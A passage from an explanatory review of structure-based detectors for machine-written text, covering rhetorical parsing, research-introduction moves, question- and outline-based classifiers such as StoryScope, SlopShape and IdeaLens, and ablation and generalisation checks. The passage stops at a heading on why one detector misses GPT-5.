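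Human and machine-written texts also use rhetorical relations in similar proportions. Li, Sheng and colleagues measured how often each relation occurs in a text and compared the results for human originals and their machine-written counterparts. The average cosine similarity was 0.84, where 1 would mean identical proportions.

Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring depth. They calculated the average number of links on the shortest path between two nodes of a tree, and found longer paths in human stories, arguments and reviews than in machine-written ones. In texts of equal length, longer paths would mean more chain-like trees, which are deeper, though Kim and colleagues interpret long paths as a sign of even branching. For example, in a text of 64 units, the two most distant units are 11 links apart if the tree branches evenly and 63 apart if it forms a chain, with each new unit joined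 to everything after it. But the human and machine texts differed in length, and longer texts also have longer paths, so the claim that human texts have deeper trees remains untested.

### How often the parser is wrong

All these features depend on a parser, and *Worth Their Weights?* (Gessler and Zeldes, 2026) shows that parsers are far from reliable. A parser scores 100 if every part of its tree has the right boundaries, nucleus and relation. The best scores from raw text were 55.1 on *Wall Street Journal* articles and 46.5 on a mixture of 16 genres. Prompting DeepSeek V4 Pro, a very large general-purpose model, gave only 28.2 and 19.4.

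The parsers are less accurate on larger parts of the tree. Even when given the correct units, they found 91% to 94% of the parts made of two units, but at most 59% of those made of 9 to 16. *What's Hard in English RST Parsing?* (2023) notes that distant relations matter more in RST than in simpler schemes because the tree has to connect whole paragraphs. A detector therefore gets less reliable information about the organisation of the document than about neighbouring clauses.

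As with event extraction, parser errors do less harm if they affect human and machine texts equally. RACE's detection rate hardly changed with a different parser (82.9% instead of 83.1%), which suggests that it needs only a rough tree. Individual relation labels are less reliable. Gessler and Zeldes found that parsers assign Elaboration too often, and that relations without a signal word such as "but" are harder to identify. If machine texts contain fewer signal words, a parser could assign Elaboration to them more often even when the actual relations are the same.

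### The moves of a research introduction

Rhetorical structure can also mean the functions that passages serve in a particular genre. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026) studied the introductions of 76 applied linguistics articles. They used the linguist John Swales's scheme, in which an introduction has three moves: establishing a research territory, opening a niche in it and occupying that niche with the new study. Each move consists of smaller steps, such as claiming that the topic is important or pointing out a gap.

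Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, wrote new introductions from the content of each paper and the works it cited. Each model wrote two introductions per paper, one with the definitions of Swales' moves in the prompt and one without, for a total of 608. A language model then labelled the steps. Its labels were 92% as accurate as those of trained annotators, although this check covered only human-written introductions.

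The machine introductions were more complete and more alike. On average they used 6.1 to 7.4 of the ten steps, compared with 5.3 in the originals. Of the human authors, 46% opened by claiming the topic was important and 32% by reviewing earlier research. The models opened with importance 58% to 84% of the time and with earlier research at most 12% of the time. Where an author had left out the niche, the gap or the claim of importance, 86% to 96% of the machine versions included it. Giving the models the definitions made them more rigid, even though the prompt allowed the moves in any order.

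Variety in the order of moves was a less consistent sign of machine writing. The human-written originals had 36 different sequences. Claude produced 24 without the definitions and 11 with them, but Qwen, an open model, produced 35 without the definitions.

A student from outside the project then judged 60 originals and 60 introductions by Claude, one at a time, and got 108 of the 120 right. The student recognised all 30 introductions written with the definitions and 24 of the 30 written without them, but wrongly flagged six of the 60 originals (10%) as machine-written. The student cited the structure of the argument in 118 decisions and the writing style in only 15. Sadallah and colleagues had explained the scheme and the models' habits beforehand, so the result shows that a person can use structure to recognise machine text, but not that readers do so without such instruction.

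Those errors suggest a wider problem with conventional genres. All three moves appear in at least 93% of each model's introductions, but also in 72% of the human ones, so a rule that flagged introductions containing all three would flag most human ones too. Teachers of academic writing use Swales' scheme to train novices, who might be expected to follow it closely. An expert found no common structure in four articles by authors who knew the scheme, but they were published researchers, not students. The usual moves also differ between disciplines, and even between branches of applied linguistics, so a detector would need human introductions from the same field as a baseline.

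## Having a language model describe the document

An RST parser can only assign relations from a fixed list. In 2026 several groups instead used a general-purpose language model to describe documents. The model reads a document and either answers questions about it or writes an outline, and a separate classifier uses the answers or outline to decide whether a machine wrote the document. This kind of detector can use properties that no parser or event extractor identifies, such as whether the narrator explains the moral of a story.

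### Turning stories into answers

*StoryScope* uses 10,272 human short stories from published anthologies. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a prompt that could have led to each story. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 each wrote a story from every prompt, apart from 24 refusals. Including the human originals, the dataset has 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words.

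The team did not write the questions by hand. It had a language model find them by comparing stories, in five steps:

1. GPT-5.1 turns each of 600 stories (six for each of 100 prompts) into a template, a form with set fields for matters such as the characters' motives, the chain of events and the handling of time. The fields follow NarraBench, a classification of narrative features that draws on literary theory.
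2. GPT-5.1 compares the six templates for a prompt, without knowing who wrote which story, and notes where they differ.
3. From these notes, GPT-5.1 proposes questions with a fixed set of answers. Three rounds produced 408 questions, and merging near-duplicates left 304.
4. Gemini 3 Flash reads the full text of every story and answers the questions, one group at a time. In a trial where it had to answer all of them at once, it skipped nearly a third.
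5. XGBoost, a program that builds gradient-boosted trees, learns to classify the answers. It adds hundreds of small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors that the earlier ones leave.

The main classifier uses 257 of the 304 questions and leaves out the 47 about style, such as sentence rhythm. It reached a macro-F1 of 93.2 on stories from 1,377 prompts outside its training data. A smaller version reached 84.8 with only 30 core questions, whose answers separated human stories from those of all five models.

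The main result hides a fairly high false positive rate. Let $h$ be the share of human stories that the classifier gets right and $m$ the share of machine stories. The paper gives the average of the two as 0.932 and the $F_1$ for the human class as 0.886. With five machine stories for every human one,

$$\frac{h+m}{2}=0.932,\qquad \frac{2h}{1+h+5(1-m)}=0.886,$$

which gives an $h$ of about 0.89 and an $m$ of about 0.98. The classifier therefore missed only 2% of machine stories but flagged about 11% of human ones.

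### How the stories differ

Some of the largest differences between the two groups are easy to recognise:

| Property of the story | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly conveys emotion through bodily sensations and metaphors | 81% | 38% |
| Mostly names emotions directly | 8% | 29% |
| The narrator comments on the theme | 77% | 52% |
| Has no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's own choices bring about the ending | 69% | 46% |
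| Presents the protagonist's choices as morally mixed | 38% | 59% |
| Refers to other works by name | 24% | 47% |

Machine-written stories tend to have a single plotline and a narrator who explains the theme. But neither property is enough to identify a machine-written story, since the narrator also comments on the theme in half of the human-written ones.

The paper's abstract also highlights flashbacks and other departures from chronological order, but human and machine stories differ only slightly in this respect. On a five-point scale for jumps in time, human stories averaged 2.40 and machine stories 2.12. A classifier that used only the questions about time reached a macro-F1 of 62.0, compared with 80.2 for one that used only the questions about characters. The paper also mistakenly reports some average scores as percentages. It states that 67% of human stories and 39% of machine stories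 break the fourth wall, but its own table gives 0.67 and 0.39 as average scores on a scale. The percentages for addressing the reader directly are also average scores.

The five models' stories also differ from one another. Gossip drives the plot in 64% of GPT's stories and in 44% to 55% of those from the other sources, and events escalate less in Claude's stories than in those from any other source. A classifier identified a story's source correctly 68.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing, and most of its errors were between models.

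*StoryScope* also presents human stories as rarer, because their answers lie farther from those of the most similar stories in the collection. In 57.8% of cases, the human story was the rarest of the six that shared a prompt. However, this measure is biased towards rating human stories as rare, because five out of six stories in the collection are machine-written. A story that differs from machine writing therefore has few close neighbours, even if it resembles other human stories. Measuring each story's distance from the centre of its own group avoids this problem, and that distance was still 22% greater for human stories. *Human Texts Are Outliers* found a similar spread among embeddings.

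The comparison is between published fiction, selected by editors, and whatever a model produced from a single prompt. Some of the differences may therefore be between practised authors and a model's default style, and an amateur's story could resemble the machine-written ones more than published fiction does.

### Repeating the method on company blogs

In *SlopShape*, Madler (2026) applied the same method to company blog posts. Madler runs Sitefire, which sells a product for making web pages more visible in AI search engines, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The code and questions are public, but researchers have to request the answers for individual posts.

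The human texts are 2,250 posts from 268 companies, all archived before ChatGPT's release. The same five models wrote 11,250 counterparts from briefs that a language model had inferred from the human posts. Blog posts have no plot or characters, so Madler had a model devise new groups of questions on topics such as evidence, audience and product promotion. Madler removed questions whose answers were unstable, nearly uniform or affected by formatting, which left 203 questions, 27 of them about style. No company had posts in both the training and the test data.

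The table compares the macro-F1 of the two detectors.

| Questions used | Stories | Company posts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| All except style | 93.2 | 97.0 |
| Style only | 85.8 | 88.1 |
| Core questions only | 84.8 (30 questions) | 90.1 (9 questions) |

Here too, most of the errors were human posts labeled as machine-written. The classifier without style questions flagged 20 of the 290 human posts (6.9%) and missed 9 of the 1,450 machine posts (0.6%).

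According to Madler, a typical machine post states its thesis and announces its structure before the first section, contrasts a modern approach with an outdated one, and ends by restating the thesis. Conclusions that restate or reframe the thesis were 65 percentage points more common in machine posts, and the contrast between old and modern was 50 points more common. A copywriter who follows a standard marketing template may well do the same.

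Madler also found five faults in the *StoryScope* team's released code. For example, the comparison prompt was written for two templates, while the paper describes six, and the code did not convert some answers into numbers as the paper describes. Madler corrected the code to match the paper. The similar results suggest that the published method works, although they cannot show which version of the code produced the original figures. They also come from the same five generators, so they are no evidence about other models.

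### Judging an outline

A questionnaire records only what its questions cover, whereas IdeaLens, the outline-based detector by Rajendhran and colleagues, covers the whole document. It is meant to identify who supplied the ideas, even if someone else wrote the words.

A language model first assigns the document to one of eight formats, such as news article, personal blog or creative writing. Each format has its own list of 41 to 62 roles that a passage can play. The roles for nonfiction include Evidence, Problem, Rebuttal and Recommendation. The model then writes an outline, typically 12 to 16 items in order, each with a role and a description of about 26 words.

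Training such a detector requires many documents whose ideas have a known source, and no large collection of these exists. Rajendhran and colleagues therefore used about a million web pages of at least 500 words that Pangram, a commercial detector, had labelled as entirely human-written or entirely machine-written. Pangram bases its labels on wording, so they had to assume that a page's words and ideas usually come from the same source.

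Next, Gemini 3.1 Pro paraphrased all the outlines to remove phrases copied from the original pages. A language model with 30 billion parameters then learned to predict Pangram's label from the paraphrased outline. Users of the finished detector can skip the paraphrasing, because it serves only to stop the model from learning style.

Rajendhran and colleagues set the threshold on 80,000 human documents, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%. Across 19 evaluations, IdeaLens detected an average of 91.1% of machine texts, with an average false positive rate of 0.6%. The best existing open detector, EditLens-3B, detected 81.8%, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. IdeaLens's detection rate varied widely, from 99% for student essays to between 65% and 92% for peer reviews, depending on the collection.

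IdeaLens detected 97% of the machine-written stories in the *StoryScope* collection and flagged 0.1% of the human ones. The questionnaire classifier caught about as many machine stories but flagged far more human ones, although it had trained on stories from the same collection. The outline may have helped by preserving specific details that fixed questions leave out, since most of the signal in IdeaLens comes from the descriptions and not from the roles. But IdeaLens also had far more training data, which may explain part of the difference.

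### One paragraph, two descriptions

Suppose a short story ends with this invented paragraph:

> The last ferry had gone, and Daniel was on it. Mara stood on the empty pier while the cold worked its way into her chest. A house, after all, is only wood until somebody forgives you inside it.

One of the *StoryScope* questions is "Does the narrator explicitly comment on themes beyond characters' perspectives?" The last sentence suggests "yes", though a reader who takes it as Mara's own thought could answer "no". Another is how the story mostly conveys emotion. The cold in Mara's chest is an embodied metaphor, so the answer is "embodied metaphors" if the rest of the story resembles this paragraph.

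The first answer becomes a 1 in the table that XGBoost reads. The second becomes four columns, one for each possible answer, with a 1 under "embodied metaphors" and a 0 under the others. By themselves, the two answers are weak evidence. If human and machine stories were equally common, their combined odds of a machine author would be

$$\frac{0.77}{0.52}\times\frac{0.81}{0.38}\approx 3.2,$$

or a probability of 76%. This assumes that the answers are independent within each group, which they probably aren't, as a story that explains its theme may also dwell on its characters' feelings. XGBoost does not need that assumption because its trees can learn from combinations of answers.

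For IdeaLens, a model might reduce the paragraph to two outline items, with role names invented for this example:

- **Event:** Mara is left alone on the pier after Daniel departs on the last ferry.
- **Reflection:** The narrator concludes that a house has no value without forgiveness.

For training, another model might reword the second item as "The story closes by suggesting that reconciliation gives a home its worth." After both steps, the moral remains, but the cold in Mara's chest is no longer mentioned. If the author had written "Mara was afraid" instead of describing the cold, the answer about emotion could change, but the outline would probably stay the same.

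### What IdeaLens treats as a machine's idea

Rajendhran and colleagues examined IdeaLens's scores for 90,000 outline items to find out what the detector responds to, and derived 79 recurring features. On new items, 64 of these features were related to the detector's scores in the expected direction, and one was clearly related in the opposite direction.

IdeaLens tends to score an item as human when its details matter to the author's point. A camera review, for example, mentioned that the battery hatch becomes inaccessible when the camera is on a tripod. An item from a machine-written review praised a speaker's "premium audio fidelity", which could describe almost any speaker. Machine ideas can also look precise without being usable, as in advice to handle technical problems through "risk reduction strategies" that the text never explains. Other signs of machine writing are claims that go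 beyond the evidence and trade-offs with no mention of the downsides.

These findings describe the detector's behaviour, so they reflect real differences between human and machine writing only to the extent that its scores are accurate. They also concern specificity and judgement more than coherence, since a vague product review can still be well organised.

### Style can still affect the answers

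*StoryScope* used templates to direct attention away from style. In an early test, the team skipped the templates and compared the full stories directly. The most useful questions were then often about things like humour and vocabulary, and only 6 of the top 20 matched those from the usual method.

But the templates affect only the choice of questions. Gemini reads the full text when it answers them, so the wording can influence its judgement of, say, how strongly a story moralises. The boundary between style and narrative is also debatable. The team kept the question about conveying emotion, which shows the largest gap of all the core questions, although an editor could change the answer by rewriting individual sentences without changing the plot.

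Madler provides some evidence that the two kinds of question measure different things. On the test posts, the classifier without style questions made 29 errors and the style classifier made 101, but they both misclassified only nine posts. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect six or seven shared errors, after allowing for the different error rates on human and machine posts. If the structural answers only reflected style, the overlap should be larger.

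IdeaLens offers better protection because its classifier receives only the outline. The paraphrasing also removed most of the human wording. A newer version of Pangram classified 8.5% of the text in the original outlines of human documents as human, but only 0.3% after paraphrasing. It could still separate the paraphrased outlines of human and machine documents with an AUROC of 0.73, so either some traces of the original wording remain or Pangram also responds to content.

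### Labels from another detector

Pangram's mistakes become part of the training data for IdeaLens. If a person wrote up a chatbot's ideas, Pangram would probably label the page as human, and IdeaLens would learn to treat those ideas as human. If a chatbot polished a person's draft, Pangram could label the page as machine-written, and IdeaLens would learn to treat the person's ideas as a machine's. Rajendhran and colleagues left out pages that Pangram labelled as mixed, which should remove some of these cases, but they did not measure how many remain.

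The paper's own data suggest that the labels are uncertain. On 500 pages that the older version of Pangram had labelled as machine-written, the newer version classified an average of only 68% of the text as machine-written, so at least one version must be wrong about much of this text. IdeaLens reproduces the older labels with an AUROC of 0.995, but that figure measures agreement with Pangram, so it is weak evidence that IdeaLens can tell who wrote the pages.

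Tests with known authorship are more informative. IdeaLens flagged only 0.01% of about 10,000 web pages from 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Its results on outside benchmarks, many of which record who wrote each text, also show that the labels were good enough for ordinary detection. Testing whether IdeaLens has also learned to recognise the source of ideas requires texts whose words and ideas come from different sources.

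### Would a human reader give the same answers?

Two people checked Gemini's answers for *StoryScope* on 240 items from 12 stories. One agreed with Gemini on 92% of them and the other on 80%, while the two agreed with each other on 77%. The paper summarises this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

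A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.84 between the annotators and Gemini, and 0.74 between the annotators. In Madler's check of 12 blog posts, the annotators agreed with each other on 94% of items and with the model on 95%, giving kappas of 0.94 and 0.95. Both annotators had ties to Madler's company.

These kappas probably correct too little for chance. Together with the agreement between annotators, they imply a chance agreement rate ($p_e$) of about 11% for the stories and 5% for the posts, but two people who answered a yes-or-no question at random would agree half the time. The rates are so low because the calculation, as Madler explains it, pools the answers to all questions in one table, as if an annotator could have given the answer to one question in reply to another. If the chance rate were 40%, for example, the kappa between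 the two story annotators would be 0.61 instead of 0.74.

A larger check produced much lower agreement. Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, chose 14 of the questions and recoded the answers for 400 machine-written stories. For 200 of these stories, Payam compared the new answers with Gemini's, question by question:

| Question | Identical answers |
|---|---|
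| Grammatical person of the narrator | 85.5% |
| Whether there is a single clear climax | 79.5% |
| Extent of jumps in time | 62.0% |
| Degree of closure | 34.5% |
| Explicitness of causes | 29.0% |
| Whether the protagonist acts or reacts | 28.5% |
| Types of relationship in the story | 2.5% |

The average over all 14 questions was 49%. One reason for the lowest figure is that a coder can select several types of relationship, and the whole selection had to match. On average, the two selections shared about 40% of the types that appeared in either.

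Payam then tested how much these disagreements affect a research finding. The test measures how much more alike two models' stories are when they come from the same prompt than when they come from two similar prompts:

$$\mathrm{RCI}=\frac{D_{\text{matched}}-D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{matched}}}.$$

The residual convergence index (RCI) compares the average distance between the answers for stories from the same prompt, $D_{\text{same}}$, with the average for stories from similar prompts, $D_{\text{matched}}$. If the distances are 0.32 and 0.40, the index is 0.20. On the same 40 prompts and 14 questions, the average index was 0.380 with Gemini's answers and 0.187 with Payam's, so Payam's answers still showed convergence, but about half as much.

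It isn't clear whose answers are better. Payam worked alone and started from AI-drafted labels. Random errors in the new labels would increase both distances and lower the index, which is the pattern Payam found. But Gemini's middle answers may also have hidden real differences. It often described a protagonist as both active and reactive when Payam thought the protagonist mostly took the initiative.

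The audit includes no human stories, so it does not show that detection fails. A classifier can use answers that a human reader would dispute, as long as the annotator gives them consistently, and Gemini's answers changed little when *StoryScope* repeated the process five times. The disagreements matter more for claims about how people and machines write. Only one audited question, on jumps in time, is among the 30 core questions. The average difference between human and machine stories on that question was just 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and agreement was only 62%, so a different annotator could plausibly find a different gap.

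### Cost and repeatability

Having a model describe every document is expensive. Answering the questions for all the *StoryScope* stories cost about $1,600, or 2.6 cents per story. Rajendhran and colleagues spent about $66,000 on outlines and paraphrases for their million web pages, but only $354 on training IdeaLens. Checking a new document with IdeaLens costs about 6 cents, or 2 cents in bulk, while a classifier of the same size that reads the text directly costs 0.05 cents. Nearly all the difference comes from the outline, for which IdeaLens relies on a commercial Gemini model. That model's published price doubles in January 2027.

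The model that writes the outlines is easier to change than the event extractor in Tian and colleagues' detector, because changing the extractor would require retraining. When GPT-5.6 wrote the outlines instead of Gemini, 98.8% of the verdicts stayed the same.

A description can also change between runs with the same text and settings, which can turn a flag into a pass for a borderline document. Rajendhran and colleagues had Gemini outline 400 documents five times each. IdeaLens reached the same verdict all five times for 94% of the 200 documents sampled at random, but for only 52.5% of the 200 whose scores had been close to the threshold.

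## Checking what carries the signal: order, content or an artefact of the data

A detector that takes a list of events or an outline as its input may still get its accuracy from vocabulary, document length or stray formatting. Researchers check for this with ablations, in which they remove one property of the input at a time and measure how far accuracy falls. They can shuffle the units of a text to remove their order, or reduce an outline to only its role labels or only its descriptions. They can also match the lengths of human and machine texts and format them all alike, which removes differences that may come from how the dataset was assembled.

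Researchers can change the input only at test time, or they can also retrain the detector on the changed input. These two approaches can give very different results. Changing the input only at test time measures what a trained detector depends on, while retraining measures how much useful information the changed input still contains.

### Shuffling the events

The event detector scores the probability of a sequence of triggers $z_1,\dots,z_m$ under a model of human writing. If $f(z_i)$ is how often a trigger occurs in human texts overall, the score splits into two parts:

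$$\log P(z)=\sum_{i}\log f(z_i)+\Big[\log P(z)-\sum_{i}\log f(z_i)\Big].$$

The sum depends only on which events the author chose, and the part in brackets depends on how those events fit together. In the earlier synopsis, the triggers *return*, *quarrel*, *burn* and *arrest* had a latent perplexity of 32. If their overall frequencies were 0.01, 0.005, 0.002 and 0.01, a score based on frequency alone would be 178, so context makes the sequence look far more ordinary.

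Context includes which events occur together as well as their order. For example, fires and arrests tend to occur in the same stories, whichever comes first. Shuffling the triggers destroys their order but preserves their frequencies and these associations.

Tian and colleagues compared the ordered triggers with shuffled ones and with a summary of the trigger counts, which ignores order. The table shows the AUROCs.

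| What the score uses | Films | News | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers in order | 0.976 | 0.912 | 0.768 |
| Triggers shuffled | 0.953 | 0.801 | 0.744 |
| Summary of trigger counts | 0.945 | 0.731 | 0.705 |

The shuffled triggers keep 95% of the separation above chance (0.5) on films, 91% on arXiv and 73% on news, so most of the signal remains without the order.

Tian and colleagues conclude that the choice of events is decisive in films, while transitions between events matter more in news and science. The news result supports this, but the arXiv result hardly does, because shuffling lowered performance by 2.4 points there and 2.3 on films. Their larger estimates of the value of order (relative gains of 25% on news and 9% on arXiv) come from a comparison with the count summary, a weak baseline. It is the first principal component of the counts, the weighted combination that varies most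 from text to text. That combination may not be the one that best separates human from machine texts, so a classifier with access to all the counts might well do better than 0.731.

The paper's main text also does not specify whether the team retrained the transformer on shuffled sequences. If the team did not, the transformer had learned only from ordered events and was tested on shuffled ones. Part of the 11-point drop on news would then come from the unfamiliar input, and order would matter less than the drop suggests.

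### Taking an outline apart

Rajendhran and colleagues ran a similar test on IdeaLens, which classifies an outline made of roles and short descriptions. They altered the outlines of 2,500 test documents without retraining the detector, and set a new threshold for each version to target a 1% false positive rate. The last row of the table instead shows a smaller model that they trained on roles alone and tested on about 49,000 documents.

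| Input | AUROC | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full outline | 0.995 | 94.7% | 2.2% |
| Roles removed | 0.993 | 93.2% | 2.3% |
| Items shuffled | 0.993 | 90.5% | 1.9% |
| Items scored one by one, then averaged | 0.972 | 60.1% | 1.2% |
| Roles alone | 0.601 | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Roles alone, model trained on roles | 0.913 | 39.0% | 1.5% |

Shuffling the items barely changes the AUROC, though it raises the share of missed machine texts from 5.3% to 9.5%. Some of that increase reflects the lower false positive rate in the shuffled test, but order probably helps detection slightly.

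The combination of items matters much more than their order. IdeaLens caught 90% of machine texts when it had all the items in random order, but only 60% when it scored each item separately. A vague recommendation is weak evidence of machine writing unless the document is full of them. Some of the drop may also arise because IdeaLens was trained only on complete outlines.

The same problem affects the 0.601 for roles alone. IdeaLens learned to use descriptions, so it performs badly without them. The model trained on roles reached 0.913, so the roles in human and machine documents do differ, but IdeaLens gains little from them when it also has the descriptions. Without a shuffled version of the test on the role-trained model, it is unclear whether the 0.913 comes from the order of the roles, which roles occur or the number of items, which also reflects the document's length.

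A writing experiment also suggests that content carries more of the signal than order. Rajendhran and colleagues took 237 human documents and had GPT-5.6 models write new ones from parts of their plans. When a model received only the themes, IdeaLens flagged 86.1% of the results as machine-written. Adding the order of the roles in the human author's plan lowered this to 78.9%, a difference of 17 documents. Adding what the author said in each item lowered it to 23.6%.

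### Why shuffling hurts one detector more than the other

Shuffling lowers the event detector's AUROC by 11 points on news and lowers IdeaLens's by 0.2 points. These results are compatible, partly because shuffling removes less information about order from an outline. The descriptions in an outline often indicate their original position, while a trigger such as "burn" does not. In the outline of one newspaper op-ed, for example, an item begins "The piece finishes by asserting", so its original place is still obvious after shuffling.

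The descriptions are also much richer than single words, and they bring IdeaLens so close to a perfect AUROC that adding order can barely improve it. Order could be informative on its own and still add nothing measurable if the content already identifies the same documents.

Training may matter too. IdeaLens learned from labelled human and machine documents, so it could concentrate on whatever separated them best. The event model learned only from human texts and has to count every transition, whether or not it helps to distinguish the two. The test data also differ. The machine texts in the event test were generated by GPT-4 and Llama 3 from known prompts, whereas those in the outline test are web pages by unknown generators. Running both detectors on the same documents, and retraining them on shuffled input, would help separate these explanations.

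### Different from human writing, or incoherent?

Tian and colleagues interpret their news result as a sign that language models have learned suitable events but not the most logical way to connect them, which is more than the experiment shows. Their score measures distance from human habits, so it also penalises a logical order that is rare in human news. Journalists often report the outcome first and the background later. A machine article that told the same events in chronological order would get a suspicious score, although some readers might find it easier to follow. Testing for incoherence would require a different measure, such as readers' judgements of whether each event makes sense after the last.

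The evidence is better for the claim that machines select different content. Detectors can still tell most human and machine texts apart from their shuffled events, and nearly all from their shuffled outlines. But some of that difference may come from what the writers knew. The author of a film synopsis had presumably seen the film, while GPT-4 had to invent a plot from a few details. Madler acknowledges the same problem with company blogs, where the human authors knew the business and the models had only a brief. For example, human posts mention specific dates more often, but a model can hardly include dates that the brief left out. A useful control would be to have a second group of people write from the same briefs. If their texts also looked machine-written, the detector would be responding to missing information.

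### Removing one feature at a time

CSFG, the detector that links sentences in a graph, attaches four numbers to each link. Park and Kim set each of them to zero in turn and averaged the results over ten runs:

| Removed from the links | Accuracy | False positive rate | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.14% | 1.57% | 4.15% |
| Similarity | 96.92% | 1.59% | 4.57% |
| Distance between the sentences | 96.89% | 1.54% | 4.67% |
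| Flag for neighbouring sentences | 96.94% | 1.69% | 4.42% |
| Transition deviation | 96.97% | 1.65% | 4.40% |

Distance contributes most to accuracy, but only by a tiny margin. The results only weakly support Park and Kim's argument that transition deviation, the feature at the centre of their theory, mainly lowers false positives. Removing it raised the false positive rate by only 0.08 points, while the rate's standard deviation between runs was more than 0.3 points. Removing the neighbour flag raised the rate more, and removing transition deviation increased missed machine texts three times as much as false positives.

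Removing one feature at a time can also underestimate how much each one matters. The deviation depends directly on the similarity, so a network that loses one can get much of the same information from the other. Likewise, the distance shows which sentences are neighbours. Removing all four numbers together would be more informative. Another test is to remove the sentence embeddings and style measures, which Park and Kim kept in every version. Until someone does, CSFG's high accuracy is little evidence that relations between sentences identify machine text.

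### Formatting

An artefact is a difference between the human and machine texts that comes from how a dataset was made and would not help tell them apart in documents from elsewhere. The shuffling detector by La Cava and Tagarelli probably benefited from one, since its human test texts had lost their line breaks. *SlopShape* had a similar problem, because its human blog posts came from web archives as plain text, sometimes without a title, while the machine posts had a title and usually headings, bold text or lists.

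Madler therefore had the annotating model answer the questions again after changing only the format. One sample consisted of 250 machine posts stripped of their markup, another of the same posts without titles, and a third of 250 human posts with their page titles added. The size of each change is the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{a}|p_a-q_a|,$$

where $p_a$ and $q_a$ are the shares of posts with answer $a$ before and after the change. Madler dropped a question if this distance exceeded twice its normal variation between runs plus 0.05. Suppose that the share of posts with numbered steps falls from 60% to 40% when the markup disappears. The distance is 0.20. If the normal variation is 0.04, the limit is 0.13, and the question goes.

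The rule removed 11 questions, all structural. Most were clearly about layout, such as the depth of headings, but one was about where the post first mentions the problem it addresses, so a question that seems to be about the argument can still depend on the format. With the remaining questions, the classifier detected at least 247 of 250 machine posts after each change of format, and adding titles changed the number of human posts it flagged by only three out of 235. Madler concedes that smaller effects may remain.

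Genre can cause a related problem. Some of the human posts were interviews, transcripts or roundups, which the models almost never produced. Leaving these out lowered the structural classifier's macro-F1 only from 97.0 to 96.2, so the classifier wasn't relying on them heavily.

### Length

Models do not reliably match a requested length. Only 7% of GPT-5.4's blog posts were within 10% of the length of their human originals. Its posts averaged 1,541 words, compared with 1,186 for people. Madler trained a classifier on word count alone and reports that it could not separate human from machine-written posts.

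Length still helps to tell the groups apart. "Short, under 800 words" is one of the ten answers that best distinguish them, and it is 27 percentage points more common among human posts. On equal numbers of human and machine posts, a rule based on that answer alone would be right 64% of the time.

Matching lengths is a stronger test. On 1,545 test posts with matched lengths, the full structural classifier scored 96.9, almost the same as before. The matching removed only 195 of the 1,740 test posts, so it may have been fairly loose. Still, the result makes it unlikely that length explains most of the accuracy.

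### Topic, date and memorisation

If the human-written documents were about ferries and the machine-written ones about tax, a detector could tell them apart by subject alone. *SlopShape* reduces this risk by matching subjects and using separate companies for testing.

Dates are harder to control. The human posts date from 2008 to 2022, and the models wrote theirs in August 2026. Madler tried to predict a human post's period from its structural answers and got a macro-F1 of 49.1, compared with 47.3 for always guessing the more common period. This suggests that these structural features changed little before 2022, but business writing may have changed since. One of the strongest signs of machine writing, presenting something as modern or next-generation, might partly reflect recent fashion.

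Memorisation can also distort the results. A generator may reproduce a human text it has seen in training, or an annotating model may recognise one. Madler looked for sequences of 13 identical words in each human post and its machine counterparts, and found them in 0.19% of pairs. Excluding the affected posts left the macro-F1 at 97.2. This is good evidence that the generators did not copy, but weaker evidence that the annotator did not recognise any posts, because it could have seen them in training without this check detecting it. Using human texts published after the annotator's training cutoff would be a better safeguard.

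### What to ask of a new detector

These checks start with the cheapest:

1. Measure the AUROC of word count alone, and of the number of sentences, events or outline items.
2. Give human and machine texts the same titles, line breaks and markup, then score them again.
3. Check that both groups cover the same subjects, genres and years, and that the human texts are newer than the models used for scoring.
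4. Train an ordinary text classifier on the same documents, to see whether the structural features add anything.
5. Remove content, labels and groups of overlapping features in turn, and retrain each time.
6. Shuffle the units, retrain, and compare detection rates at the same low false positive rate.

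## Testing on new generators, other kinds of writing and shorter texts

A detector can pass all these checks and still fail on documents unlike those its builders used, such as texts by a newer model, in another genre or only a few sentences long. To measure how much each difference matters, a tester should change one at a time and keep the detector and its threshold fixed. A user who meets an unknown generator has no labelled examples for choosing a new threshold, so choosing one during the test would hide some of the errors that user would see.

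When a detector with a fixed threshold is tested on a new generator, only the machine texts change, so the detection rate may fall but the false positive rate stays the same. A new kind of writing changes the human texts too, so the detector may also flag more honest authors' work as machine-written.

### New generators

Park and Kim tested CSFG, their sentence-graph detector, on three models whose text was not in its training data. Each model wrote 500 texts by continuing the first 30 tokens of a document, and they compared each set with the same 500 human documents. The table gives the share of each model's texts that a detector identified as machine-written.

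| Detector | False positive rate | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSFG | 0.7% | 80% | 38% | 85% |
| CoCo | 18% | 90% | 56% | 97% |
| SeqXGPT | 33–43% | 56% | 59% | 46% |
| DeTeCtive | 32–48% | 51% | 61% | 45% |

CSFG had caught 96% of machine-written texts from familiar generators. SeqXGPT had been 93% accurate on those generators but did little better than guessing on the new ones. The false positive rates of SeqXGPT and DeTeCtive vary between generators, which should not happen with the same human texts and a fixed threshold, so their rows are less reliable.

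CSFG flagged about three of the 500 human documents. All three comparisons use those same documents, so they give only one measurement of the false positive rate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.8%.

The test changed the task as well as the generator, because much of the training data consisted of other kinds of text, such as answers to questions. Part of the drop from 96% to 80% or 85% may therefore come from the prompt. All three models had the same prompt, so the much larger drop on GPT-5 needs another explanation.

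### Why CSFG misses GPT-5

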